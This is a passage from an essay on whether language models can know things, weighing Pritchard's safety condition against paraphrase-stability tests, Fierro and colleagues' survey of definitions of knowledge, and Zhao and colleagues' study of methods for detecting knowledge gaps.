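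To infer safety from a low flip rate, we would need a reason to expect the untested cases to turn out well too. In Pritchard's example, the newspaper's readers have such a reason because its staff check the numbers. If a model passes every sum to a calculator and a program confirms that the model entered the right figures, we have a similar reason to expect that a new wording won't change the result.

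Results for individual items also allow finer distinctions than Pritchard makes. He judges generative AI as a whole, but in Faghih and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1's correct answers were much more stable on competition problems than on obscure factual questions. It seems wrong to count an error about a minor historical figure against the model's answer to a sum that it gets right in every wording.

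Pritchard could reply that someone who simply trusts a chatbot makes no such distinctions. They believe whatever the chatbot says, and on that basis they could easily believe something false. This is a good reply for indiscriminate users, but a person who accepts a model's answers only on subjects where tests have found them stable and correct has a narrower basis for belief. That person also relies on the test results, which are the kind of independent support that Pritchard says can lead to knowledge. Stability tests are therefore better seen as a way of following his practical advice than as a refutation of his argument.

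Asking the same chatbot again in different words is a poorer check because leading models often give the same wrong answer to every wording, as the financial test showed.

One can also question whether users should care about safety in Pritchard's sense. A user who agrees with *Beware of Safety* that only the believer's safety from error matters could reasonably choose between two chatbots by comparing how often each fails on the questions the user expects to ask, without settling whether either provides knowledge.

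### Knowledge without a safety condition

A measured frequency fits other definitions of knowledge better. Fierro and colleagues formalised five definitions for language models. They asked 105 people, including about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, to rate informal versions of the definitions from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagreed" means a rating of 1 or 2.

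| Definition | What the model needs in order to know a statement | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | The statement is true, and the model believes it and all that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | The statement is true, and the model believes it with a justification that researchers can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
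| Knowledge as a basic state | The statement is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | The statement is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful belief | The model believes the statement, and this leads to correct predictions on relevant matters | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

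The survey links the second definition to Nozick and the third to Williamson, but neither definition includes sensitivity or safety, so the survey doesn't measure how popular a safety condition would be.

The first definition requires consistency under paraphrase, because two paraphrases of a statement imply each other and a model that believes one has to believe the other. A single flip can therefore count against knowledge here too, but because it shows that the model is incoherent, not that an error could easily have happened.

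Rewording tests also cannot fully measure coherence. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals and that they lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers contradict each other, so under the first definition the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. Yet it might say that they are mammals however the question is worded, and so get a perfect stability score.

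According to Fierro and colleagues, the same model knows it under two of the other definitions. It gave a correct step-by-step explanation, which they accept as a justification. It also meets the useful-belief definition, because its false belief about mammals and eggs is right for nearly all mammals.

Of the definitions, useful belief is the one that a measured frequency could most directly establish. Its formal version requires the model to be likely to believe the relevant consequences of a statement, with a suggested threshold of 95%. But most of the philosophers rejected this definition. Both groups liked the virtue definition best or as much as any other. If Pritchard is right that generative AI is indifferent to the truth, no model meets the virtue definition, however stable its answers are.

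The respondents also disagreed about whether language models know anything:

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The difference between 34% and 31% is about one person. The respondents were volunteers, recruited mainly through mailing lists and research groups. They answered in or before 2024, about much weaker models than today's. Still, few ruled out knowledge in non-human entities generally (22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists), so most of the doubts were about language models specifically.

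### Tests that disagree about what a model knows

If researchers had an independent way to tell whether a model knows an answer, they could check whether stable answers are the known ones. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods intended to detect whether a model knows an answer. Three use the probability of the model's answer, its stated confidence, or a classifier trained on its internal activations. In the other three, researchers ask the model whether its answer is correct, ask whether it needs more information, or add a "none of the above" option and treat choosing it as a sign of ignorance.

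The methods were tested on six open models, using 1,000 test questions from each of two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. For each question, a method classifies the model as either knowing the answer or having a gap in its knowledge. With Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, some pairs of methods gave the same verdict on only 7% of the questions, whereas two coin tosses would agree about half the time.

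Agreement as low as 7% probably means some methods reported a gap on almost every question and others on almost none. If one method reports a gap on 95% of questions and another on 5%, and their results are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on 9.5%. Two other results fit this explanation. On the same benchmark and model, the confidence question and the activation classifier agreed on 98% of questions, and Zhao and colleagues found that some methods used absurd thresholds, such as requiring a confidence of 0.98. The 7% is therefore a worst case. For the same model on MMLU, the confidence question and the "none of the above" method agreed on 54% of questions.

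Individual methods were unstable too. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the answer options on MMLU, the method that asks Mistral-7B whether its answer is correct changed its verdict on 37% of questions. Yet the method's usual score for detecting gaps barely moved under small changes to the prompt, another case where an average stayed steady while individual results changed. Some of the changed verdicts may have been appropriate, because shuffling often made the model choose a different answer, and its confidence in the two answers could differ.

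Larger models did not reliably solve the problem, and some methods were less consistent on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than on versions with one or three billion parameters. On the 70-billion-parameter model, most of the methods agreed with one another on roughly 80% to 94% of MMLU questions, but the method of asking whether the answer is correct agreed with each of the others on only 52% to 55%. A researcher who used that method to check a stability score could therefore reach very different conclusions from one who used any of the other five.
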